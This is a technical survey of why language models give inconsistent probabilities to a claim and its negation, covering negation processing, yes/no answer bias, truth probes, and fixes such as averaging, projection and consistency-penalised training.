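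Larger models now seem to handle negation better. When Yoon and colleagues negated questions that models had answered correctly, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 changed their answers 39%, 47% and 63% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original answer in 40% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52%. A model makes this error when it answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

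Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This suggests that the word "not" affects their answers, but too weakly to overturn a confident one. If the word had no effect, confidence should have made little difference.

Experiments inside the models support this. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift normally weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens a default alternative, such as "Paris". This fails if the weakening is too slight or if the default alternative is the answer the model should avoid.

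*How Language Models Process Negation* traces a similar conflict to the later layers of the network. When six open models completed sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", the negation shifted their preferences the right way in 95% to 98% of cases, but often not far enough. When the researchers stopped the later layers from drawing on earlier words in the prompt, Llama-3.1's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, so those layers were overriding a correct adjustment. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, and the 67.8% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best cutoff point for each model.

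The wording of a negated yes-or-no question can change how a model answers it. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". It answered "yes" 23.5% of the time with the first wording and 84.5% with the second. The model can evidently handle negation, and it probably took the second wording as an invitation to agree, as many people would. Someone who tested only that wording would wrongly conclude that the model misses "not".

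Missing "not" can't be the main cause of Qwen3.8-27B's first-token gap, because the shortfall was even larger for "either Y or Z".

### A preference for "yes" or "no"

A lean toward "no" could explain that result, because it lowers the probability of "yes" for every kind of statement. It could also explain why Qwen often rated a claim near 0 without rating its negation near 1. Suppose the coherent probabilities for a claim and its negation are 0.12 and 0.88. If the lean subtracts 2 from the log-odds of "yes" in both cases, the answers become 0.02 and 0.50. But when Qwen writes its probabilities as numbers, they lean slightly toward "yes", so any lean toward "no" is specific to the first-token readout rather than a general tendency to disagree.

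The preference shows up even in questions without negation. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model Hasan and colleagues tested, got 99.7% of the unnegated questions right when the answer was "yes" and 3.0% when it was "no". Of the 29 models, 15 leaned toward "yes" and 14 toward "no", some only slightly. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results describe direct answers. On yes-or-no questions, *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean toward "no" in every model it tested, and less bias in larger and instruction-trained models. The direction of the lean evidently depends on the models and the questions.

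If the answer words themselves cause the gap, replacing them with neutral letters should remove it. The experimenter has to swap the letters' meanings halfway through, in case the model also prefers "A" to "B". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) made the reverse change, replacing "A" and "B" with "yes" and "no". In English, this increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. All but one of the models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means the opposite, which suggests that the word itself, rather than an opinion, caused the increase.

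Neutral answer letters don't always remove the bias. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models gave positive judgments 39.9% of the time on a continuous scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between two neutral letters. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models also showed a separate bias toward the word "no".

A model's tendency to answer "yes" could come from a bias toward the word, the option's position or an affirmative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these effects in ten recent models. Huang asked the models about 20 moral dilemmas in forms such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", varied the order of the options and repeated the questions with neutral labels.

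For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the signed gap was −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning the model said "no" to almost everything. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the words themselves and −0.21 to their position. By the same figures, the gap would be −0.49 with "no" first. With neutral labels, the model showed almost no preference for either verdict, so changing the labels should remove most of its bias.

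GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem, in that recoding its answers would make it look worse. With reasoning off, its signed gap was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test. With neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and other sets of labels gave the same direction. In the yes-or-no version, a pull toward the word "no" may have canceled this out.

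"Approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, because one can be indifferent, so some of the answers Huang counts as biased could be coherent. But this can't easily explain why the results change with the order of the options. The bias was also largest on dilemmas where the model had no clear opinion and nearly vanished where it did, as expected from a lean toward one answer (see the opening table).

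Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It brought Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's gap stayed near −0.08 at higher reasoning settings, but its pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement the gap alone would not have shown. In *AMEL*, Temkit flipped the question to separate the influence of the word in earlier answers from the influence of the verdict, but the result was inconclusive.

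### Treating statements as text

Asher and Bhar argue that the problem is built into language models. Their proof has three premises:

- A model's probabilities for all the strings it could write, up to a given length, add up to one.
- At least one string other than the claim and its negation has a probability above zero.
- The probability of a string is the model's degree of belief in what the string states.

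The model's beliefs in a claim and its negation must therefore sum to less than one. Suppose someone asks about the weather, and the model gives "It is raining" a probability of 0.02 and "It is not raining" 0.01. The other 0.97 goes to replies such as "Take an umbrella". If these two probabilities are treated as beliefs, the signed gap (their sum minus one) is −0.97.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third is doubtful. "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" express the same belief, yet a language model has to divide probability between them as possible replies. Asher and Bhar recognize that a rational believer would treat the two sentences alike, and they conclude that language models are bound to be incoherent, but one could equally conclude that string probabilities aren't beliefs.

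The proof doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions. There, the experimenter measures the probability of "yes" after each of two prompts, and these probabilities come from separate distributions that each sum to one. A model can assign "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the claim and 0.3 for the negation without violating the proof's premises about strings. The proof also implies that the sum for a claim and its negation is always too low, but the sums of Jev's probabilities and Qwen's written numbers were usually too high.

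It does apply when a researcher scores whole sentences by how likely the model is to write them. Ettinger's robin test comes close to this, since it compares how likely different endings are, rather than judgments of truth.

Asher and Bhar also attribute the asymmetry to language models processing "not" as one more token instead of an operation on the whole statement. But a network can learn to combine tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that Llama-3.1 and Mistral build a representation of phrases like "not gas", which makes "solid" and "liquid" more likely. The paper found evidence of this in more than 80% of examples.

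Their remedy for a negated statement is to calculate the probability of the statement with the negation removed, then subtract it from one. This improved accuracy by 13% on one set of inference problems and 91% on another. But subtraction makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one whatever caused the gap, so the improvement isn't evidence for their diagnosis.

### Two authors who disagree

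Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, identifies a different problem in the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting text. In the paper's example, two authors each write half of the training data. Author 1 always asserts a claim and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes in a formal style 70% of the time and a casual style 30% of the time, and author 2 does the reverse. Dragonevskiy calls the difference between the two percentages, 0.4, the correlation between style and author.

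A perfect predictor that sees the formal style will infer who is probably writing:

$$P(\text{author 1} \mid \text{formal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7$$

It therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in casual text.

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Negation | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A bettor can sell the claim to the model at 0.7 in the formal style and buy it back at 0.3 in the casual one. This earns 0.4 whether or not the claim is true, or 0.2 if the total stake is limited to one unit, as in Andrews and Sarkar's measure. More data won't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. Its use of style is also sound, since style is evidence about the author in this data. But it causes problems when a user picks a style for reasons unrelated to the claim.

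Each column of the table sums to one, so the theorem doesn't explain a gap between a claim and its negation in the same context. Dragonevskiy states this limit. The theorem can still help explain a gap if the negated question is written in a different style from the original. If the original sounds formal and the negation casual, their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.7, and the signed gap is +0.4. Reversing the styles gives 0.3 and 0.3, and a gap of −0.4. An experimenter can test for this by asking both questions in both styles and checking whether the gap disappears when the styles match.

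Dragonevskiy tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Betting on the differences between the formats earned an average of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked. This is only weak evidence for the theorem, because the formats also had different answer words, and a preference for one of those words would have the same effect.

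Large gaps also appeared within a single format. For the smallest model's answers in Russian, the median guaranteed profit on a claim and its negation was 0.472, which means an absolute gap of 0.94. The two-author theorem can't explain this gap. Dragonevskiy attributes such gaps to limits in what models can represent and cites Asher and Bhar's proof for negation, but that proof doesn't cover these questions either.

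Results from the 7-billion-parameter model suggest another explanation, a bias toward one answer, which would cause gaps where the model is uncertain. The model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, which it had learned well, but very inconsistent about the heights of mountains and lengths of rivers, which it had learned less reliably. A failure to process "not" should have caused large gaps for capitals too.

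For reward models, the way developers ask raters is another possible cause in training, but its effect remains untested.

### Answers about the wrong statement

A model may understand a negated question and still report the probability of the original event, as GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did in its forecasts. The numbers then look the same as if it had missed the "not", and only its written reasoning distinguishes the two errors.

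Guo and Cui (2026) test for this kind of confusion in *BeliefScope*. They pair each statement with its complement and ask for judgments first in a general answer format, then in one that names the statement each answer refers to. If the gap shrinks with the second format, at least some of it came from uncertainty about what the number meant.

The experimenter's software can produce the same error. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one option's label matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the meaning of some answers. The check for a low total probability on the answer words did not detect the problem, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. It's therefore worth testing any new readout on a few obvious facts before looking for causes inside the model.

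### What the model represents internally

Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to test whether a model's internal state separates true statements from false ones. If the state separates them correctly but the model's answers don't, the fault is in how the model turns that state into an answer.

Li and colleagues note that researchers can train a probe without using any correct answers by requiring its outputs for a statement and its negation to sum to one. A probe could meet this requirement without tracking truth, either by always answering 0.5 or by answering 1 when a sentence contains "not" and 0 when it doesn't. The method needs safeguards against both.

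Other probes learn from statements labeled true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes almost always scored false negated sentences as more true than true ones, giving an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both kinds of sentence.

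The early layers seem to encode whether Paris and the country match, before the model has applied "not". The researchers separated the information about truth into a part that reverses with negation and a stable part. At layer 7, the reversing part explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the stable part about 0.10. By layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and the stable part dominated in later layers.

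This helps explain a disagreement in earlier work. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes fail on negated statements, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the result depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the second paper found that probes carried over well to simple logical variations. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements as a success, which is a low standard.

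For simple facts, the middle layers of a small model can contain the right answer to a negated statement. This fits with the finding that later layers override a correct adjustment. But it doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it answers, because a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. The results also don't extend to harder questions. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts carried over less well to these tasks.

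### Learning from denied claims

A model might also come to believe a claim by training on texts that deny it. LessWrong user gabeorosan trained models on false documents with various warnings attached. When the warning was simply "The document below is false", the models still largely came to believe the documents. Belief was significantly lower when the warning came from a credible expert or attributed the text to a known fiction author. This is one person's informal experiment, so it is weak evidence but a reason to investigate further.

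Even if the effect is real, a model that learns a false claim can still be coherent. A gap would arise if denials made the model more likely to accept the claim and also more likely to accept its negation. An experimenter could test for this by training a model on denied claims about invented people and places, and asking about each claim and its negation separately before and after training.

### From pattern to cause

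Several causes can act on one model at once and cancel each other out, as may have happened in GPT-5.6 Luna. The table lists which causes to suspect first and how to check for them.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions get nearly the same probability, and gaps are largest for confident answers | The model misses "not" or adjusts too little | Replace "not X" with "either Y or Z" |
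| Only questions like "Is it not correct that" fail | The model reads the question as an invitation to agree | Ask "Is it incorrect that" |
| Sums are nearly always too high, or nearly always too low, and gaps are largest for uncertain answers | The model prefers an answer word, a position or a verdict | Use neutral letters, and swap their meanings and order |
| The gap persists with neutral letters in every order | The model prefers the affirmative or negative verdict | Compare with ratings on a continuous scale |
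| The direction of the gap changes with the readout | The readout adds its own bias | Check each readout on obvious facts |
| The reasoning is right but the number fits the original claim | The model reports on the wrong statement | Name the statement in the answer format |
| Probabilities of whole sentences sum to far less than one | The sentences compete with every other possible text | Ask yes-or-no questions instead |
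| The gap disappears when both questions use the same style | The model treats style as evidence about the author | Ask both questions in every style |

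## Reducing the gap without training

A developer who can't retrain a model can still adjust its answers. The adjustment that takes the least compute rescales each probability separately, without asking the model extra questions, but it can't make the probabilities of every claim and its negation sum to one. Suppose a model gives two claims 0.7 each and their negations 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaling gives both claims the same new value, so it can fix both pairs only by also giving both negations the same value. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compares three ways of calibrating token probabilities. On a rule about mutually exclusive spatial relations, Gemma 3 12B scored 18.5 with one method and 59.4 with another. On negation, scores were similarly poor with all three.

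The remaining methods combine the answers to several related questions.

### Asking both ways and averaging

Asking the negated question gives a second estimate of the same probability. If a model assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.6 to "not supported", the second answer implies 0.4 for "supported". The average of 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for the negation. Averaging the two estimates takes two calls to the model instead of one.

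Averaging always lowers the total squared error of an incoherent pair. Let $t$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ and $1-n$. Then

$$(p-t)^2 + \big(n-(1-t)\big)^2 = 2(m-t)^2 + \frac{(p+n-1)^2}{2}$$

The left side is the pair's error before averaging, and $2(m-t)^2$ is its error after. Averaging therefore reduces the error by half the squared gap, or 0.045 in this example.

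| Squared error, before → after | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.09 → 0.2025 | 0.49 → 0.3025 |
| Negated question | 0.36 → 0.2025 | 0.16 → 0.3025 |
| Total | 0.450 → 0.405 | 0.650 → 0.605 |

The guarantee covers the claim and its negation as a pair, so the error on the original question can still grow. If the claim is true, that error more than doubles.

Averaging the answers to both wordings is a sensible default when neither wording is known to be better, but it may not be worth the extra model call when one is. In Yuan and colleagues' forecasting test, the Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones, an average of 0.164. Averaging the two answers would lower that figure by a quarter of the average squared gap between them, to about 0.152 if the scores came from single runs or 0.161 if they came from ten-run averages.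 Neither is better than using the original questions alone.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model assigns every claim the correct probability, 0 or 1, but assigns every negation 0.5. Half of the claims are true, so both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Averaging would turn each correct 1 into 0.75 and each correct 0 into 0.25, so the model's probabilities for the claims would be less accurate and no longer calibrated.

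How much averaging helps also depends on what caused the gap. If a model adds 0.15 to every "yes" probability, coherent values of 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.7 and 0.6, and averaging recovers them exactly. If the model overlooks "not" and answers 0.9 to both questions, averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, which discards an answer to the original question that may have been good. The gap is zero after averaging in both cases, so measuring it again can't show whether a good answer was lost.

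Dividing each probability by the sum of the two also closes the gap, but unlike averaging, it can increase the squared error. For example, it turns 0.3 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation into 0.75 and 0.25. If the claim is false, the pair's total squared error rises from 0.90 to 1.125. Averaging 0.3 with 1 − 0.1 gives 0.6 for the claim, leaving 0.4 for its negation, and lowers the error to 0.72.

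In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this division on questions about dice, where they could calculate the true probabilities. Gemma 2 9B's written answers for an event and its complement had an average absolute gap of 0.137. Division nearly eliminated the gap, but the mean squared error rose from 0.093 to 0.101, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues didn't report plain averaging, but the formula above also holds when $t$ is a true probability, so averaging would have lowered the error by at least $0.137^2/4$, from 0.093 to 0.088 or less.

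### Asking about related events together

Asking about a claim and its negation in one prompt takes only one call. Andrews and Sarkar found that when GPT-OSS-120B made stock forecasts, asking about an event and its complement together significantly reduced the guaranteed profit. When one prompt covered all 14 events, the profit fell nearly to zero, about what rounding would produce. Grouping alone doesn't explain the improvement, because pairing events that were neither complements nor nested made the forecasts less coherent.

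When a single prompt asks for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, the model may just subtract its first answer from one. This makes the second answer consistent with the first but leaves any error in the first. An experimenter can check for this by asking the two questions in both orders. If a model gives the claim 0.7 and the negation 0.3 when the claim comes first, but gives the negation 0.6 and the claim 0.4 when the negation comes first, it is still inconsistent, even though each pair of answers sums to one.

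On the dice questions, Zhu and colleagues also presented both events in one prompt and let Gemma reason before answering. The gap nearly disappeared, and the mean squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.07. Some or all of the gain in accuracy may come from the reasoning, since the prompt for separate questions asked only for an "intuitive" number.

Grouping doesn't help when two users ask opposite questions in separate conversations, unless the developer's software adds the other user's question to each prompt. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts in groups.

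### Repeating the question

Repeating a question and averaging the answers removes only random variation. If a model answers 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation every time, the gap is still 0.3 after a hundred repeats. This is why five repeats did little for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied, while averaging ten runs helped Yuan and colleagues' noisier forecaster much more.

Averaging answers across runs can't make this measure worse, because the guaranteed profit on the averaged answers is never higher than the average profit on the separate runs. But it multiplies the number of runs needed, so it makes sense to repeat a small sample first and see how much the answers vary.

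### Adjusting forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which uses their imaginary trader to correct forecasts. For the negation check, it works as follows:

1. The program writes the negation of the user's question.
2. It asks the underlying model for a probability for each question.
3. It finds the consistent pair of prices that guarantees the trader the largest profit, and returns the price of the original question.

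For a complement pair, the third step amounts to averaging log-odds instead of probabilities:

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{n}{1-n}\right)$$

If a model answers "yes" to a claim with probability 0.7 and to its negation with probability 0.6, the two estimates that the claim is true are 0.7 and 0.4. Their ordinary average is 0.55, and averaging their log-odds gives 0.555. The methods differ more when one answer is extreme. With "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.745 and the log-odds average is 0.909, because averaging log-odds gives the confident answer more weight. Averaging log-odds also exactly removes any bias that adds the same amount to the log-odds of every "yes".

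The program's forecasts can still be inconsistent. If a user asks the negated question, the program negates it again, and the result may be worded differently from the original question. The underlying model can then give the two wordings different probabilities. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure repeatedly, using each round's adjusted forecasts as the input to the next.

When only negations are checked, the number of model calls per question doubles with each round, reaching 16 after four. Using all ten of the paper's checks would take 49 calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or nearly six million, for four. The paper estimates that with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, this would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

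They therefore tested only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini on questions from the news. Each adjusted version in the table went through four rounds. For the last column, they used the law of total probability to compare each forecast with forecasts conditional on other events.

| | Unadjusted | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed negation checks | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
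| Failed paraphrase checks | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Failed "and" checks | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Failed conditional checks | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Average inconsistency, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation greatly reduced failures on negation, but the forecasts became less accurate and less consistent overall. Most of the loss of accuracy came in the first round, when the Brier score rose to 0.204. The guarantee for averaging covers the total error on both questions, so the error on the original questions alone can still rise. GPT-4o-mini may have forecast the negated questions less accurately, and the adjustment would then have brought some of that error into the original forecasts.

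Misread negations could also explain the failures on "and". Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7, so the adjustment leaves A at 0.3. If the model gives "A and B" 0.2 but misreads the longer negation and gives it 0.4, the adjustment raises "A and B" to 0.38. This makes "A and B" more likely than A, although the model's original probabilities were in the right order.

The paraphrase and total-probability versions were somewhat more accurate than the original forecasts. Paleka and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and conclude that adjusting forecasts for one check doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

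### Moving to the nearest coherent values

Another approach, projection, takes the answers to a set of related questions and moves them to the nearest coherent values. For a single complement pair, this is the same as averaging. If exactly one of three labels applies and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, projection subtracts 0.1 from each so that they sum to 1.

Dragonevskiy extends the error guarantee to these larger sets. If the method chooses the values with the smallest total squared change, the total squared error falls by at least that amount in every possible outcome. In the running example, each answer moves by 0.15, so the total squared change is again $0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$. Individual answers can still get worse.

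Dragonevskiy applied projection to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers about 412 real-world statements, arranged in pairs. Accuracy on negation pairs rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, while accuracy on paraphrase pairs fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is fewer than 14 statements, so it could be due to chance.

Both results are possible because projection makes the two answers in a pair agree, usually by following the more confident one. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.6, so one verdict is right and the other wrong. Projection changes the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, which makes both verdicts right. If the model instead gives a true claim 0.7 in one wording and 0.2 in another, both become 0.45, and both verdicts are wrong. Accuracy improves only if the more confident answer is right more often than not, which isn't a safe assumption for a model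 that does little better than guessing.

### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

Zhu and colleagues' main method uses the model's embedding of each question instead of its written answers. The embedding is the list of numbers that the network has computed at the last token of the prompt, just before it produces an output. The method leaves the language model unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internals and trains a second, much smaller network.

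The small network compresses each embedding into ten numbers and learns to reconstruct the embedding from them. In alternating training rounds, the researchers reverse the sign of the first number and have the network produce the embedding of the complementary question instead. For example, it must turn the embedding of "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?" into that of the question about rolling any other number. The first number therefore has to encode the difference between an event and its complement. The researchers treat it as log-odds, $z$, so that reversing its sign gives the complement's probability.

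Training used 1,728 dice questions and their complements, without the true probabilities or the model's answers. On 480 new questions with other combinations of dice, the average absolute gap was 0.038, compared with 0.137 for Gemma's written answers. The gap wasn't zero because the network processes each question separately, and the two values of $z$ aren't always exact opposites. The mean squared error was 0.101, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.093 for written answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced the gap on the training questions from 0.24 to 0.07 but increased the error from 0.097 to 0.113.

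The method also doesn't determine which sign means "likely", since training would work equally well with every $z$ reversed. This probably explains why probabilities recovered from some of Gemma's earlier layers correlated strongly but negatively with the true ones, as low as −0.79. A few questions with known answers would be enough to set the sign. For a developer who only wants consistent numbers, averaging is far simpler, and on these questions it would also have been more accurate.

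### When to abstain

Averaging produces an answer even when the model has contradicted itself. The alternative is to abstain and send the case to a person. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) tests a version of this on two sets of factual questions. A judge tries both to verify an answer and to refute it, and abstains if it succeeds at both or neither. This method raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, but the judge decided fewer cases and used about twice as much time and text. In most abstentions, the judge had both verified and refuted the answer. The equivalent for a pairwise judge is to ask it for the better answer and the worse one, and to abstain if it names the same answer twice.

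With probabilities, it makes sense to abstain when the two estimates lead to different decisions. In the newspaper example, the two answers imply expected losses of $3,000 and $6,000 from publishing. If the story is worth $2,000, the newspaper shouldn't publish under either estimate, so the contradiction doesn't affect the decision. If the story is worth $4,000, the estimates lead to opposite decisions. Averaging them gives an expected loss of $4,500, which would mean rejecting the story, but an editor should probably look at it first.

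At a threshold of 0.5, this rule sends a pair to a person whenever the probabilities for the claim and its negation fall on the same side. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a person would review 32 of the 480 pairs with Jev, but 200 with Qwen's first-token probabilities. Reviewing 200 pairs would defeat the purpose of using a model. If most of those contradictions come from a consistent bias toward "no", averaging the log-odds is the better first step, because that bias is weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer. The developer can then abstain on cases still close to the threshold.

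A developer can use a sample of cases with known answers to check whether the original question, the negated question or the average of the two gives the most accurate results. If the original question is clearly the most accurate, as in Kato's example, the developer should use its answer and ignore the negation.

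## Training on both wordings

Averaging leaves the model inconsistent, so every question takes an extra call. Training could make the model's first answer consistent, and developers can attempt this in three ways.

The simplest method is to add negated examples to the training data. For each true statement, the developer adds its negation and labels it false. The model learns each example separately, so training doesn't compare its answers to a statement and its negation. The method also works only when someone knows whether the statement is true.

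Alternatively, the developer can penalize disagreement within each complement pair. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works for events that haven't happened yet. A broader version scores a set of related answers together, such as the probabilities of a claim, its negation and several mutually exclusive alternatives.

### A loss with three terms

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Dragonevskiy combines three terms. For a claim with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $n$, the loss is

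$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lvert p+n-1\rvert}{2} + \mu\left[(p-t)^2 + \big(n-(1-t)\big)^2\right]$$

where $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The task term rewards correct answers to ordinary factual questions. The agreement term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the guaranteed profit from betting against the pair. The calibration term, weighted by $\mu$, is the pair's squared error, and it applies only to statements whose truth is known. Dragonevskiy also penalizes differences between a claim's probabilities in two question formats.

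The table shows why the agreement term isn't enough. In every row, the claim is true.

| Claim and negation | Agreement term, before weighting | Calibration term, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The agreement term is zero for a good answer, a confidently wrong one and a useless one. Only the calibration term separates them.

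By the identity behind averaging, a pair's squared error includes half the squared gap, so the calibration term also penalizes the gap. Training on both wordings with the calibration term alone should therefore make a model more consistent. The agreement term should matter most for statements that nobody has labeled true or false.

### Adding negated examples

Early attempts to improve how models handle negation mostly changed the training examples. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on synthetic negated sentences, using a loss that lowers the probability of wrong words. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, needed no labels. Their program took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and reversed the meaning of the second. For example, after a sentence about a computer screen staying blank, "It didn't display any images" became "It displayed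 some images". BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, learned to distinguish real continuations from reversed ones. In a separate task, they saw only the first sentence and predicted whether the next one contained a negation.

The program removed negations as often as it added them. If it had only added them, a model could have done well by treating "not" as a sign of a fake sentence.

Accuracy on CondaQA, the benchmark with four versions of each passage, rose by 1.8 to 9.1 points. Consistency, the share of questions answered correctly for all four versions, didn't always rise. The larger BERT model's consistency rose from 3.6% to 11.1% after it learned to spot reversed sentences. For the smaller BERT model, training to predict negations raised accuracy from 45.4% to 47.2% but lowered consistency from 3.4% to 2.7%.

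Other researchers build logical relations into training. Dragonevskiy cites Calanzone and colleagues (2024), who used a loss based on a fixed set of facts and rules. Andrews cites Betz and Richardson (2023), who found that self-training made models trained on synthetic text more coherent.

### Baseline measurements

The most direct test of an agreement penalty is Dragonevskiy's series of experiments from September 2026. Before each main experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote the criteria for success in a dated file. No outside registry holds these files, so the only evidence for the dates is the author's own records.

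The first experiment tested whether small models were incoherent enough to be worth training. It used 600 groups of related statements about real places and invented entities. The main measure covered negation, paraphrases, "and", and transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). The median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, which met the planned condition for abandoning the project.

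| Model | All relations | Negation, Russian yes–no questions | Negation, English true–false questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 |

Dragonevskiy accepted that result for the combined measure but continued, because the results for negation alone looked much worse. The combined median did not show this because a model can pass the tests of paraphrase, "and" and transitivity by answering everything with the same confidence. This explanation came after the results, so the negation figures gave a reason to run new experiments but did not confirm a prediction.

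A later check showed that some of the low scores came from overconfidence. Dragonevskiy measured how informative each probability was with

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This score is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9 and about 0.92 for 0.99. For Qwen2.5-7B, about nine-tenths of the answers on every relation scored above 0.70, which means probabilities above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. Many of the statements were about invented entities, for which such confidence is unfounded. SmolLM3-3B gave more sensible answers, with much higher confidence about real things than about invented ones.

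### Training with an agreement penalty

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways, with four runs each. The control runs used only the task term. The other runs used the same data but added the agreement term with a weight of 1. Neither set used a calibration term. The "chain" questions in the table state a series of comparisons and ask what follows from them.

| | Before training | Task only | Task and agreement |
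|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training made the model much more accurate but less consistent on negations. The agreement term reduced the median absolute gap, which is twice the profit, from about 0.66 in the control to about 0.006.

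But half of the runs with the agreement term collapsed, and their accuracy on chain questions fell to chance. Either the model assigned a probability of 0.5 to everything, or its probabilities were extreme and consistent but had little to do with the truth. One of the four runs reached the intended result, with a median profit of 0.006 on negations, 85.5% accuracy on facts and 97.5% on chains. Accuracy on facts fell by an average of 7.3 points, so the experiment failed its accuracy criterion.

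The next experiment added the calibration term with a weight of 0.5 and reduced the agreement weight to 0.3. This version and the task-only control each had ten runs. In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy removed the agreement term but kept the calibration term, to find out which term was responsible.

| Terms in the loss | Median profit on negations | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
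| Task | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task, calibration and agreement | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

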